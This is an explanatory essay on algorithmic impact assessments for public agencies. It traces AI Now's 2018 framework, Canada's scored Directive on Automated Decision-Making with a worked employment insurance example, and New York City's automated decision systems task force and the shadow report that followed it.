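# AI Now's 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessment Framework and What Became of It

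## The 2018 proposal and its procedure

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented examination of what an automated decision system may do to people. "System" here means more than a program. It takes in the software, the data, the rules around them and the staff who use the results, wherever these together make or support decisions about individuals or communities. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that public agencies carry out such an assessment before they acquire a system. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker were the other two authors, and the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, published the text in April of that year. The framework has five elements:

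1. The agency assesses its own existing and proposed systems for their effects on fairness, justice and bias.
2. Outside researchers get access to the systems and track their effects over time.
3. The agency gives public notice of its systems and assessments before it acquires anything.
4. The public comments, and the agency deals with open questions.
5. Government gives people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

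By 2018, American courts were using risk scores to predict which defendants would reoffend, police departments were forecasting crime with software, and school districts were rating teachers by statistical model. Outsiders could rarely examine these systems. Few agencies had to disclose what they used, so the public depended on journalists, researchers and records requests. The requests worked badly. When a media law class at the University of Maryland asked about criminal risk assessment algorithms in all fifty states, the students sometimes had to explain to officials what such an algorithm was. AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, which accompanied its 2017 annual report, had already called on agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using systems that nobody could audit or test. It cited a successful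 lawsuit by Texas teachers against their school district and evidence of racial bias in a court risk score.

Early in 2018, AI Now addressed a shorter version of the proposal to the task force that New York City was assembling to study its own algorithms, as Litman-Navarro reported in *How to Create Socially Responsible Algorithms, According to A.I. Institute*. The passages Litman-Navarro quoted, on disclosure and on taking an agency to court, reappeared almost word for word in the April text. In Apolitical's *New York writes new rules to rein in government by algorithm*, Reisman called the aim "fundamental justice", meaning that people should be notified when these systems make major decisions about them and have a chance to contest their use. Reisman also wanted public servants to know what their own systems were doing.

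### The environmental model and other forerunners

The proposal's main model was an environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. As *NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026) describes the process, an agency unsure whether the effects will be significant first writes a shorter environmental assessment, and commonly stops there with a finding of no significant impact. If it expects significant effects, it writes a full environmental impact statement, which covers the project's unavoidable harms, the alternatives, and the resources the project would permanently use up.

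Federal regulations long required an agency to weigh all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and to name its preferred one in a draft statement, as Selbst explained in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). The agency took public comment twice, once on the scope of the study and once on the draft, and the final version had to answer opposing views. Courts could reject a statement that skipped a step but could not overrule the choice of project, so an agency could document serious damage and still go ahead. According to Behimer and Courchesne, no challenge to the substance of an agency's decision under the act has ever succeeded.

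Reisman and colleagues conceded that environmental impact statements had not solved environmental degradation. They valued the process because it had made agencies more sensitive to environmental concerns and had informed the public about technically difficult projects. Selbst described one way this can work, in which agencies design some of the harm out of a project early to avoid writing a full statement, because it is expensive and its disclosures could embarrass them.

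Since 2018, the federal government has been cutting back the environmental review procedure from which the AI Now framework borrows. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that courts owe agencies substantial deference when they review environmental impact statements. In July 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, several agencies made publishing draft statements optional and reduced the opportunities for comment. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which had written the government-wide regulations, issued its final rule removing them in January 2026. Time and paperwork are a large part of the official case against the old process. EPA (2026) reports that the average final statement runs 661 pages and takes four years, and proposes to limit its own to two years and, in ordinary cases, 150 pages.

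The framework also had forerunners closer to computing. US agencies already wrote privacy impact assessments when they bought systems holding personal information, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Reisman and colleagues sharply contrasted their framework with the European one. The EU requirement binds companies as well as public bodies, and an organization that finds a high risk must consult its data protection authority. But the organization does not share the assessment with the public, outside researchers have no built-in role, and individuals have no way to contest the result through the process. The AI Now framework covers fewer organizations, because it includes companies only as vendors, but it lets many more people take part.

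Selbst's own proposal came closest. It would require police departments to write "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting predictive policing. Departments would explain their design choices and measure how well each candidate system worked. They would also measure its disparate impact, meaning the uneven burden it placed on groups such as racial minorities. They had to include the option of adopting no system. They also had to write the statement before committing money, because an official who has already committed it is unlikely to conclude that the project should stop. Selbst wanted judges to review the substance of the choice too, within limits.

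AI Now extended the idea from the police to public agencies in general and added researcher access after deployment. This access addresses a long-standing complaint about environmental impact statements, which describe a project at one moment and are not then updated. However, the framework doesn't require the comparison of alternatives that Selbst proposed. An agency must argue that its chosen system does the affected communities more good than harm, but need not compare it with a rival product or with buying nothing.

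### The New Orleans case

Reisman and colleagues pointed to New Orleans as an example of what an assessment might prevent. Type Investigations (2018), working with The Verge, had just published Ali Winston's account of a policing program there that almost nobody in the city knew about. In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement giving the city free use of software from Palantir, a data-mining company. Because the company provided it as philanthropy, the deal never went through public procurement. Police analysts used the software to trace links between people, addresses, cars, weapons and social media posts. Starting from every shooting between 2011 and 2013, they compiled a list of roughly 3,900 people they considered at highest risk of involvement in gun violence because of a connection to an earlier shooter or victim. The city used such lists to choose people for meetings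 where officials offered job training and social services and threatened prosecution for any new offense.

Reisman and colleagues wrote that if the police had gone through an assessment first, the system would have faced more rigorous review and possibly outright rejection, and the city might have dealt with many of the objections without losing public trust. They did not trace the case through the separate steps of their procedure, so any such tracing is an illustration based on the facts Winston reported.

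They also noted that the city let the contract lapse after reporters exposed it. The timing weakens this as evidence that disclosure works. The third extension was due to expire on February 21, 2018, days before the story appeared, and the mayor's office announced in March that it would not renew, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). Exposure may have prevented a fourth extension, but it did not end the contract early.

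### Definition and disclosure

Before an agency makes its final decision to use a system, it must publish a definition, a disclosure, a self-assessment and a plan for researcher access. It may release them together or one at a time, but in that order. The duty applies however the agency acquired the system. Reisman and colleagues stated this explicitly because police in Seattle had acquired a drone through a federal grant, and police in New York and Los Angeles had bought surveillance equipment with money from private foundations. A rule limited to purchases would not have covered the gift to New Orleans.

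The agency starts by publishing its own definition of "automated decision system". It does this at least once, even if it believes it has no such systems, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable. The definition should be narrow enough to exclude a spell-checker used on meeting notes, but broad enough to include systems that assign children to schools or allocate housing. Reisman and colleagues suggested tailoring the wording to each field. An education agency's definition, for example, might cover any tool or statistical model that evaluates an individual teacher's performance. They warned against simply copying the European definition of profiling, which concerns the evaluation of individuals and would miss police software that forecasts crime by location.

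A definition limited to software that issues scores, or that decides without a person, would have excluded the New Orleans program. In 2016 a Palantir engineer, Courtney Bowman, advised the police against giving people numerical risk rankings and praised the existing practice of keeping human analysts involved. The framework's broader idea of a system, which includes the people who interpret the output, would have covered the program.

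Next the agency discloses each system it has or plans to acquire, with its purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable. Vendors may object that these details are trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues doubted that trade secrecy could reasonably cover a system's existence, the reason for buying it or the results of the agency's own assessment. Their remedy was for the agency to ask the vendor, before signing a contract, to waive restrictions that would block outside review. At minimum, they wrote, the contract should waive secrecy over testing, validation and disparate impact. They expected this to benefit vendors whose products are easy to study, and saw a vendor's refusal as a sign that its product conflicted with public accountability.

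With disclosure in 2012, the New Orleans council would have known what its president, Jason Williams, learned from a reporter six years later. The council still would have had no veto, because it does not approve police contracts under the city's "strong mayor" form of government. Any change would have depended on public pressure on the mayor.

### Self-assessment

The agency then examines the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and sets out how it will respond. Ideally it decides in advance which issues to examine, so that assessments are comparable. It writes a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else. It also explains how the system will benefit the communities it affects, judged by those communities' own goals. To learn those goals, the agency has to talk to the communities before the formal comment period. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to do this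 work themselves because they thought agencies should be experts on their own systems and would become better buyers through practice.

AI Now asked agencies to look for two kinds of harm. An allocative harm denies people a resource or an opportunity, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a zip code. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that reinforces its subordination. AI Now's example was Google's photo software, which had labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In AI Now's view, research on algorithmic bias had focused heavily on allocative harms. It expected agencies to have difficulty predicting social and cultural harms, especially in communities their staff did not belong to. In Corpus Christi, Texas, for example, residents of a historically Black neighborhood reached a multi-million-dollar settlement after an environmental assessment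 failed to anticipate that a highway would segregate them further.

Both harms are easy to find in New Orleans. The list affected allocation by helping determine who was offered help and who received closer attention from prosecutors. It also marked people as likely shooters or victims because of whom they knew. Some of those links came from field interview cards, on which officers recorded encounters with residents even when they made no arrest. The police chief judged officers partly by how many cards they filled out, and they filled out more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012. The *Times-Picayune* had revealed this policy in 2010, so an assessor in 2012 would already have had reason to question the data.

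### Researcher access

Before acquiring a system, the agency also proposes how outside researchers will examine it once it is running. Reisman and colleagues suggested giving researchers access within about six months of deployment. If the self-assessment looks inadequate, researchers can use the comment period to ask for a review before deployment.

The framework relies on researchers because few residents have the time or training to audit software, and because some harms show up only in aggregate. For example, an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that more than 80 percent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. For many systems, researchers could work from inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm, without the source code, though they would often need training data or a record of past decisions.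 The agency keeps a public log of who has access and on what basis. Affected communities can suggest researchers they trust and help frame the questions, and the researchers publish their findings, after an embargo if necessary.

New Orleans had suitable researchers available. Nicholas Corsaro and Robin Engel of the University of Cincinnati evaluated the city's violence reduction strategy and helped design the gang database used for the forecasts, but neither knew that the forecasts existed. Corsaro found that homicides fell across the city, but that the targeted Central City neighborhoods had no statistically significant decline coinciding with the program's start. Jeff Asher, who ran the analysis for the police, said at a Palantir conference in 2014 that the method could identify 30 to 40 percent of shooting victims. That figure doesn't show how many of the 3,900 people on the list neither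 shot anyone nor were shot, or whether names were added before or after the shootings. A researcher with the list and its dates could have checked both.

### Comment, challenge and renewal

The agency can invite comments on everything at once or hold a separate round for each publication. Reisman and colleagues saw an advantage in settling the definition and the list of systems before the assessment and the access plan, because early openness builds trust and later rounds can then bring in new evidence. They did not specify how an agency must respond to comments, whereas the environmental regulations had required a response to opposing views. In New Orleans, even Ronal Serpas, the police chief when the program began, later said the council and the public should have known about it.

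Under the proposal, if an agency refuses to fix a problem after the comment period, people can take the agency to an oversight body or to court. The grounds include hiding a system that any reasonable definition would cover, accepting overbroad claims of trade secrecy, and missing or ignoring an important concern in the self-assessment. Reisman and colleagues went further than environmental law because they wanted the public to be able to stop a system that fails to benefit the communities it affects, which requires judging the outcome as well as the paperwork. They did not say what standard a judge would apply or which body would hear complaints. An agency cannot provide this recourse by itself, because a new right to sue generally has to come from a legislature.

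Without such a route, the challenge in New Orleans came late, through a criminal case. In March 2018 Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering and drug conspiracy, asked a judge to reopen his case because prosecutors had never disclosed any Palantir material. A spokesman for the district attorney replied that the software had played no role in the prosecution, but Hickerson's lawyer said that one of the prosecutors had admitted in court to using it. The judge later allowed subpoenas for records on the software. A challenge under the framework would have come before the police first used the software and would not have required a conviction.

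Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a schedule. Reisman and colleagues gave every two years as an example. Renewal reopens the comment and challenge processes. A light update is enough if the system, its setting and the need for research access have changed little.

Under a two-year cycle, New Orleans would have reassessed the program in 2014 and 2016, and by then the program had changed. The city held eight group meetings with people at risk from 2012 to 2014 but only three in the following three years, while the police continued to use Palantir for law enforcement. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, seven completed vocational training, 32 found work at some point through referrals, and police detained 50 afterward. A light update to the assessment would have been hard to justify because the program had begun by combining an offer of help with the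 threat of prosecution, and mainly the threat remained.

### Weaknesses the authors foresaw

Reisman and colleagues wrote that assessments would not solve every problem, and they described several ways the procedure could fail. An agency might treat it as a box to tick, as critics say employers do with sexual harassment training. The right to challenge was their main defense against this. Agencies have less reason to want that right than any other element of the framework, and less power to create it.

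Outside review could leave researchers and the communities they work with monitoring government systems without pay, a burden Reisman and colleagues called an "unfunded tax". In-house auditors would draw a salary, but they might come to share the interests of the agency they audit or face conflicts of interest. Reisman and colleagues proposed three remedies: an independent oversight body for the whole government, similar to an inspector general's office, with a budget for research and community engagement; community review boards to steer research proposals; and a fund to pay external auditors. They left the choice among these to each jurisdiction and did not estimate the cost of any of them.

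## Canada's scored questionnaire and its record

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had to comply with it a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for those departments, wrote the Directive and maintains the questionnaire at its center. The AI Now framework has no scores or levels, but a department's answers to the Canadian questionnaire produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

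### Where the Canadian assessment came from

Canadian officials had started work on their assessment before AI Now published its report. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien*, which summarizes a 2019 article by McKelvey and MacDonald, traces the work to a 2017 white paper on digital disruption. The Secretariat then collected comments, mainly from experts, on a document about responsible AI, and turned that document into a draft assessment in March 2018. The draft covered five factors: the system's impact on people, its impact on government institutions, data management, complexity and fairness.

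Canada therefore can't have got the idea from the April report. It might have got it from an earlier text, such as AI Now's submission to New York's task force or Selbst's 2017 article.

Later in 2018, Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Secretariat, listed three of Canada's goals in *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The text cites a poll from May of that year, so it is later than AI Now's report, which had listed four goals.

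| Reisman and colleagues | Corriveau |
|---|---|
| Build agencies' capacity to evaluate systems and foresee problems such as disparate impact or due process violations | Increase capacity to evaluate systems, including problems such as unmonitored outcomes or procedural fairness violations |
| Tell the public which systems affect their lives | Provide openness and transparency, with published results |
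| Give outside researchers a continuing opportunity to audit systems | Provide a mechanism for external review |
| Let the public respond to a system and dispute its use | Provide a mechanism for public consultation |
| No equivalent | Recommend governance, oversight or design changes suited to the system |

The first row is the closest match. "Procedural fairness" is roughly the Canadian legal term for what Americans call due process, so Corriveau's version reads like the American goal adapted for Canadian lawyers. Corriveau doesn't mention AI Now, but it seems likely that someone at the Secretariat had read the April report, or that both texts drew on a common source. Either would explain the wording of the goals, but not the scored form, which grew out of the March draft. Corriveau's list also leaves out the public's ability to dispute a system.

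Corriveau's reason for the project was public trust. In the May poll, only 30 percent of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who gets government support such as employment insurance, and 28 percent accepted the use of AI in carrying out policies such as those on who may immigrate. Corriveau called scoring the project's greatest challenge. The team had built two scoring systems and considered neither optimal.

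### How the scoring works

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. The current instructions, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, recommend that a team with mixed expertise fill in the form. The team completes it when design begins and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. The department publishes the second version on the government's open data website in English and French.

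The form has 65 questions about risk, which add up to the raw impact score, and 41 about precautions, which add up to the mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
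| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score reaches 80 percent of its maximum, which now takes 62 points, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. With R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score:

- final score = 0.85 × R if M is at least 62, and R if it is lower
- percentage = final score ÷ 169 × 100

A result of up to 25 percent puts the system in Level I (little or no impact). Level II (moderate) runs from 26 to 50 percent, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

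The deduction is all or nothing, and it can change a system's level. A system with 95 raw points scores 56 percent, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 48 percent and it moves to Level II, but with 61 its score stays the same. On the arithmetic alone, a department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other precautions are worth up to 67 points.

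A team that doesn't know an answer is instructed to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about a precaution, but when it is about a risk, not knowing makes the system look safer. However, the question list in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes "unsure" as an answer on whether the training data are representative or biased, with a request to explain why.

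### What each level requires

The main requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) were as follows.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice that a system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
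| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any denial | Individual, with any denial | Individual, with any denial |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | By a human | By a human |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A department could also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The duties that applied at every level included getting legal advice, testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

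The department chooses its own reviewers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience and must be able to get a security clearance, and the department should allow them perhaps one to three months. They first check the answers on the form and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But Level I systems get no peer review, so no reviewer checks whether a department was right to put a system in that level.

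### A worked example: employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning tool give a practical example of a Level I result. Officers recalculate a person's employment insurance benefit when new information arrives. This creates about 300,000 work items a year, and created more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on older claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The program could then close the claims with no predicted change and give officers the rest.

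The tool received a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 raw points: four for using personal information, four for combining several sources, four for connecting to other computer systems, and six in total for smaller items. The department rated the effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", and each rating added one point.

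An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists maximums of 126 for the raw score and 46 for the mitigation score, which appear to be the ones used for this result. With those maximums, the raw score is 24 percent, and three more points would have put the tool in Level II. The mitigation score is 63 percent, too low for the deduction.

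Level I required the department to publish a general explanation of the system, but not to get a peer review, notify claimants, train staff or obtain anyone's approval to operate it. It also did not require a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's standard study of how a measure affects different groups, and the department reported that it had not done one on the data. The department had consulted no one outside the federal government.

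The department itself identified the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. It put the model's accuracy on claims with no change at 90 percent. This could mean that the model finds 90 percent of unchanged claims, or that 90 percent of the claims it marks as unchanged really are. Only the second figure would show how often the program closes a claim it should have recalculated. The department planned random manual checks, and officers would recalculate the claim of anyone who inquired, but people who don't know that software helped close their file have little reason to inquire.

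A reviewer would have had reason to question several of the department's answers. The department took four risk points because the tool connects to other computer systems, then took a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to explain why it expected brief, reversible effects, little effect on rights, and little effect on dignity and privacy. It said it expected little environmental harm because officers could focus on claims that needed attention.

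### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

The Secretariat's staff still found serious gaps in the Directive after an earlier review led to a first round of amendments. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed out in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the Directive covered services to the public but not decisions about federal employees, even though the government had been found to be using AI in hiring. Departments had to get peer reviews but not publish them, and the rules didn't specify when a review should take place. It was also unclear when a department had to release its assessment. The Directive required tests for bias in the data but not in the model, and it didn't define the "meaningful explanation" it promised people.

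The April 2023 amendments addressed each of these points. They brought hiring, performance management and security screening within scope, required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, and strengthened the rules on bias testing and explanations (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). The Secretariat later published its own assessment, for a staffing pilot called Knockri, on the Open Government Portal, which gives the release date as February 2024.

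The 2023 amendments also added questions about why a department wants to automate and whether it has considered non-automated alternatives. The written requirement goes further than AI Now's framework, which did not require agencies to compare alternatives. The employment insurance team answered that it had considered them, and explained its choice with the same sentences about the backlog.

The Secretariat updated the Directive again in mid-2025, according to the *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft the Secretariat had circulated for comment, would have closed several gaps seen in the employment insurance case. It proposed extending notice and training to every level and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. Departments would also have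 to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed a change to "increase and verify" compliance. Before a system launched, a senior official would approve a summary of how it met the Directive and send the summary to the Secretariat, which would publish a yearly overview. The questionnaire's current instructions refer to the approval of assessments and to the new reporting subsection, so at least these parts of the draft seem to have been adopted.

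The draft reduced transparency in one respect by removing departments' duty to release source code that the government owned. That duty had included exceptions for sensitive material. Officials reasoned that no other federal rule still required the release of source code.

The questionnaire also grew, from around 80 questions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which took at least 35 minutes to complete, to 106 now. The 2025 question list covers whether a variable might stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and which groups the system will harm most. It also covers how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks, which was the most important question for employment insurance.

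### The record

Departments were slow to publish. Bitar and colleagues counted five assessments published on the open data website between April 2019 and the third review, which officials date to 2022–23. They offered three explanations: the Directive applied only to systems developed or bought after April 1, 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the rule or understood what it covered. The first two would matter less over time, but the third is a failure of the Directive itself. The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action, although the possible penalties ranged from extra training to fines for individuals.

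More federal bodies have since used the questionnaire. Kaye reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) that the employment and transportation agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had put systems through the process. According to the Open Government Portal, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published assessments of tools for work permits and privately sponsored refugees, and in August 2025 it published one of facial recognition for passports.

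The federal government's register of AI systems listed 409 in November 2025. It would be wrong to treat every entry without a published assessment as a violation. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system needs an assessment only if it meets five conditions:

- A covered department uses it. About 97 institutions qualify, but the Canada Revenue Agency does not.
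- The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after April 1, 2020.
- It contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It affects real clients, even if only in a pilot.

The Directive requires an assessment for a tool that summarizes an applicant's file for an officer, even though the officer makes the decision, but not for a spam filter or a chatbot that directs people to government websites. It also covers software that follows fixed rules and contains no AI, so some systems that need an assessment may not belong in an AI register. To calculate a fair compliance rate, someone would have to check each system against the five conditions.

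The exemption for older systems is the hardest to defend from AI Now's point of view, because its framework began with the systems an agency already had. The exemption matters particularly for immigration. Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* notes that IRCC has used advanced analytics and machine learning since 2018, and a tool from that period needs no assessment until the department changes it significantly. To address worries about automated refusals, IRCC's own AI strategy rules out autonomous systems that can refuse an application. This is stricter than the Directive for systems at Levels I and II.

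Publishing an assessment also does not guarantee that a tool's rules will be public. IRCC's work permit assessment (2023) put the tool in Level II, with a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. In it, the department warned that it might withhold the tool's rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Applicants could still learn from the form that rules existed and how risky the department thought they were.

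### The five elements in Canada

Canada also has agencies assess themselves, but its process is more uniform than the one AI Now proposed because every department answers the same questions and gets a score on the same scale.

Canada weakened public notice. AI Now wanted agencies to disclose a system before acquiring it, but a Canadian department publishes its final assessment just before launch, when it has usually already spent the money. Selbst warned about this situation. In place of researcher access, Canada requires peer review before launch, but only for systems rated Level II or higher, and the department selects the experts. The government keeps the right to let outsiders audit proprietary software, but researchers cannot demand to audit it.

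Canada's process omits the public comment on individual systems that AI Now proposed. The form records whether a department consulted the general public, clients or Indigenous organizations, and gives points for consultation, but a department can answer no and proceed. The Secretariat did invite comments on the 2025 amendments.

The Directive keeps the right to challenge only for individual decisions. Departments must tell people about any existing ways to appeal, and the 2024 draft added that these should be timely, effective and easy to use. Someone whose benefit was miscalculated can contest the amount, but the Directive gives them no way to contest the Level I rating that let the department run the system without peer review.

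## New York City's task force and the rules that followed

New York City appointed a task force to suggest rules, whereas Canada's Directive bound federal departments. The law behind the task force, which began as a much stricter bill, left the city free to ignore the suggestions.

### From source code to an advisory task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would also have let the public inspect and test the systems. *Confronting Black Boxes*, AI Now's history of the affair (Richardson 2019), reports that Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the results these systems produced.

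At a hearing in October, most public speakers supported the bill. City officials doubted that agencies could carry it out, and warned that publishing code could weaken security and help people game the systems. Under one compromise draft, the mayor would have published a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose, and either a plan for releasing technical information or the reasons for withholding it. The draft also added a task force. The final version kept the task force but dropped all the disclosure requirements. The Council passed it 47–0 in December, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

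AI Now published its framework three months later, so the law cannot have come from it. But the task force could still have recommended the framework's procedure. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reprinted the law in its final report. The law asked for recommendations on six matters:

- which systems any new procedures should cover
- how people could get an explanation of a decision that a system helped make
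- how the city could find out whether a system fell disproportionately on people of a particular race, age, disability or other protected status
- what the city should do for people harmed by such a system
- what information would let the public assess how each system works
- whether the city could archive its systems and their data

This covers public notice and part of what a self-assessment would examine. Access for outside researchers and public comment before a purchase are missing.

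The task force could not compel an agency to hand over records. Local Law 49 did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information or anything that would interfere with police operations. The chair could keep members out of meetings where such information might come up. The law applied only to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, and the task force had to dissolve 60 days after reporting.

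De Blasio announced the appointments in May 2018. The task force had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers. The co-chairs were city officials. Six agencies had seats, including the police and education departments. Members from outside government included the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, the civil rights lawyer Vincent Southerland and Meredith Whittaker, one of the framework's four authors.

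AI Now had written a procedure that the task force might recommend, its co-founder had a vote on the recommendations, and it belonged to a coalition of advocates and researchers pressing the task force from outside. Rashida Richardson, who edited *Confronting Black Boxes*, was AI Now's director of policy research and had testified before the Council. Her judgments about who wasted time are those of a participant, but the official report confirms the main facts.

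### Where the work stalled

The task force got stuck on defining an automated decision system and disclosing the systems in use, which are the first two steps of the AI Now procedure.

Local Law 49 defined the systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make or help make decisions. Read literally, this includes a spreadsheet used to add up a column. Some task force members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it covered every important system. Others thought it would overwhelm agencies with trivial cases and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. They considered alternatives for months and never agreed on one.

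AI Now's framework avoided this problem by letting each agency write its own definition, but the task force was looking for one definition to cover everything from school admissions to policing. In August 2018 the coalition proposed a definition covering any tool or procedure meant to support or replace people's judgment in decisions affecting human welfare, which could still include a spreadsheet. *Confronting Black Boxes* later proposed that agencies publish the kinds of systems they excluded, such as short-lived spreadsheet formulas, and their reasons for doing so, and that the public be able to challenge an exclusion.

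In May 2019 the task force published a checklist for deciding what counted as an automated decision system. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund objected that the checklist's definition was too narrow, in comments included in AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). In its November 2019 report, the task force said the law's definition was too broad.

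Members from outside government had also been asking which systems the city used. At a Council hearing in April 2019, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said the city did not plan to produce a list for the task force or the public. The co-chairs admitted that the task force had not reviewed any city systems in the nearly eleven months since its appointment. A week later AI Now published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. The 2017 compromise draft would have led to an official list.

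The task force's report gives the other side of this dispute. Some members thought it was hard to pick out examples under such a broad definition, and worried that sharing them could breach privacy, security or vendors' proprietary rights. The city eventually worked out a legal review, and the task force examined four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. These were enough to try out a set of questions but could not settle the argument about the definition. That argument depended partly on how many systems a broad definition would cover, which nobody had counted.

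Records requests were a poor substitute for a list. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the task force that it had sued the police for records on predictive policing and won a court order. It then waited almost another year for some of the documents and still did not fully understand how the system worked.

The task force could have dealt with some problems without a definition or a full list. AI Now pointed to the software that matches students to high schools. An error had sent 144 students false rejections from one sought-after school, yet families could appeal an assignment only on limited grounds, such as medical hardship, which did not include a mistake by the system. AI Now asked the task force to recommend specific changes to appeals processes like this one. Agencies could have made those changes immediately, but the final report contains only general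 advice on handling challenges.

### The official report and the shadow report

De Blasio released the task force's report on November 19, 2019. The task force mainly recommended creating a central office, which it called an "Organizational Structure," to guide agencies and answer the public's questions. The office would write criteria for ranking systems by priority instead of a new definition. The criteria would include whether a system used personal information, how easily someone could explain it, and how large and lasting its effects might be. Agencies would deal with their highest-priority systems first.

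The task force collected more than 400 recommendations and adopted only what its members could agree on, which sometimes meant choosing general over specific wording. Some members wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report left those powers out.

AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes* on December 4. It was a shadow report, meaning a counter-report by groups outside government, but its contributors had not yet seen the official report and so did not review it. *Confronting Black Boxes* recommended an algorithmic impact assessment and cited the April 2018 framework, which AI Now had also published, as its source. The two sets of recommendations differ on all five elements.

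| Element | Task force | Shadow report |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Agencies assess high-priority systems for disproportionate impact | Agencies assess all existing and proposed systems, and new ones before acquiring them |
| Researcher access | Agencies may bring in outside experts for parts of an assessment | Outside researchers get archived input data and other relevant records |
| Public notice | Agencies publish information in stages, after legal and security review | The city publishes a list of all systems, with no exceptions |
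| Public comment | Agencies invite comments where law and operations allow | Agencies take comments on every assessment and respond before finalizing it |
| Right to challenge | Existing appeals, plus an online portal for questions and comments | A new right to sue when a system causes an injury |

The shadow report also filled some gaps in the 2018 framework. Agencies would have to respond to public comments. If a system caused harm or disproportionately affected a protected group, the agency would have to stop using it immediately where a comparable manual process existed. Otherwise, it would have to redesign the system with members of the affected community. A permanent independent body would enforce these rules.

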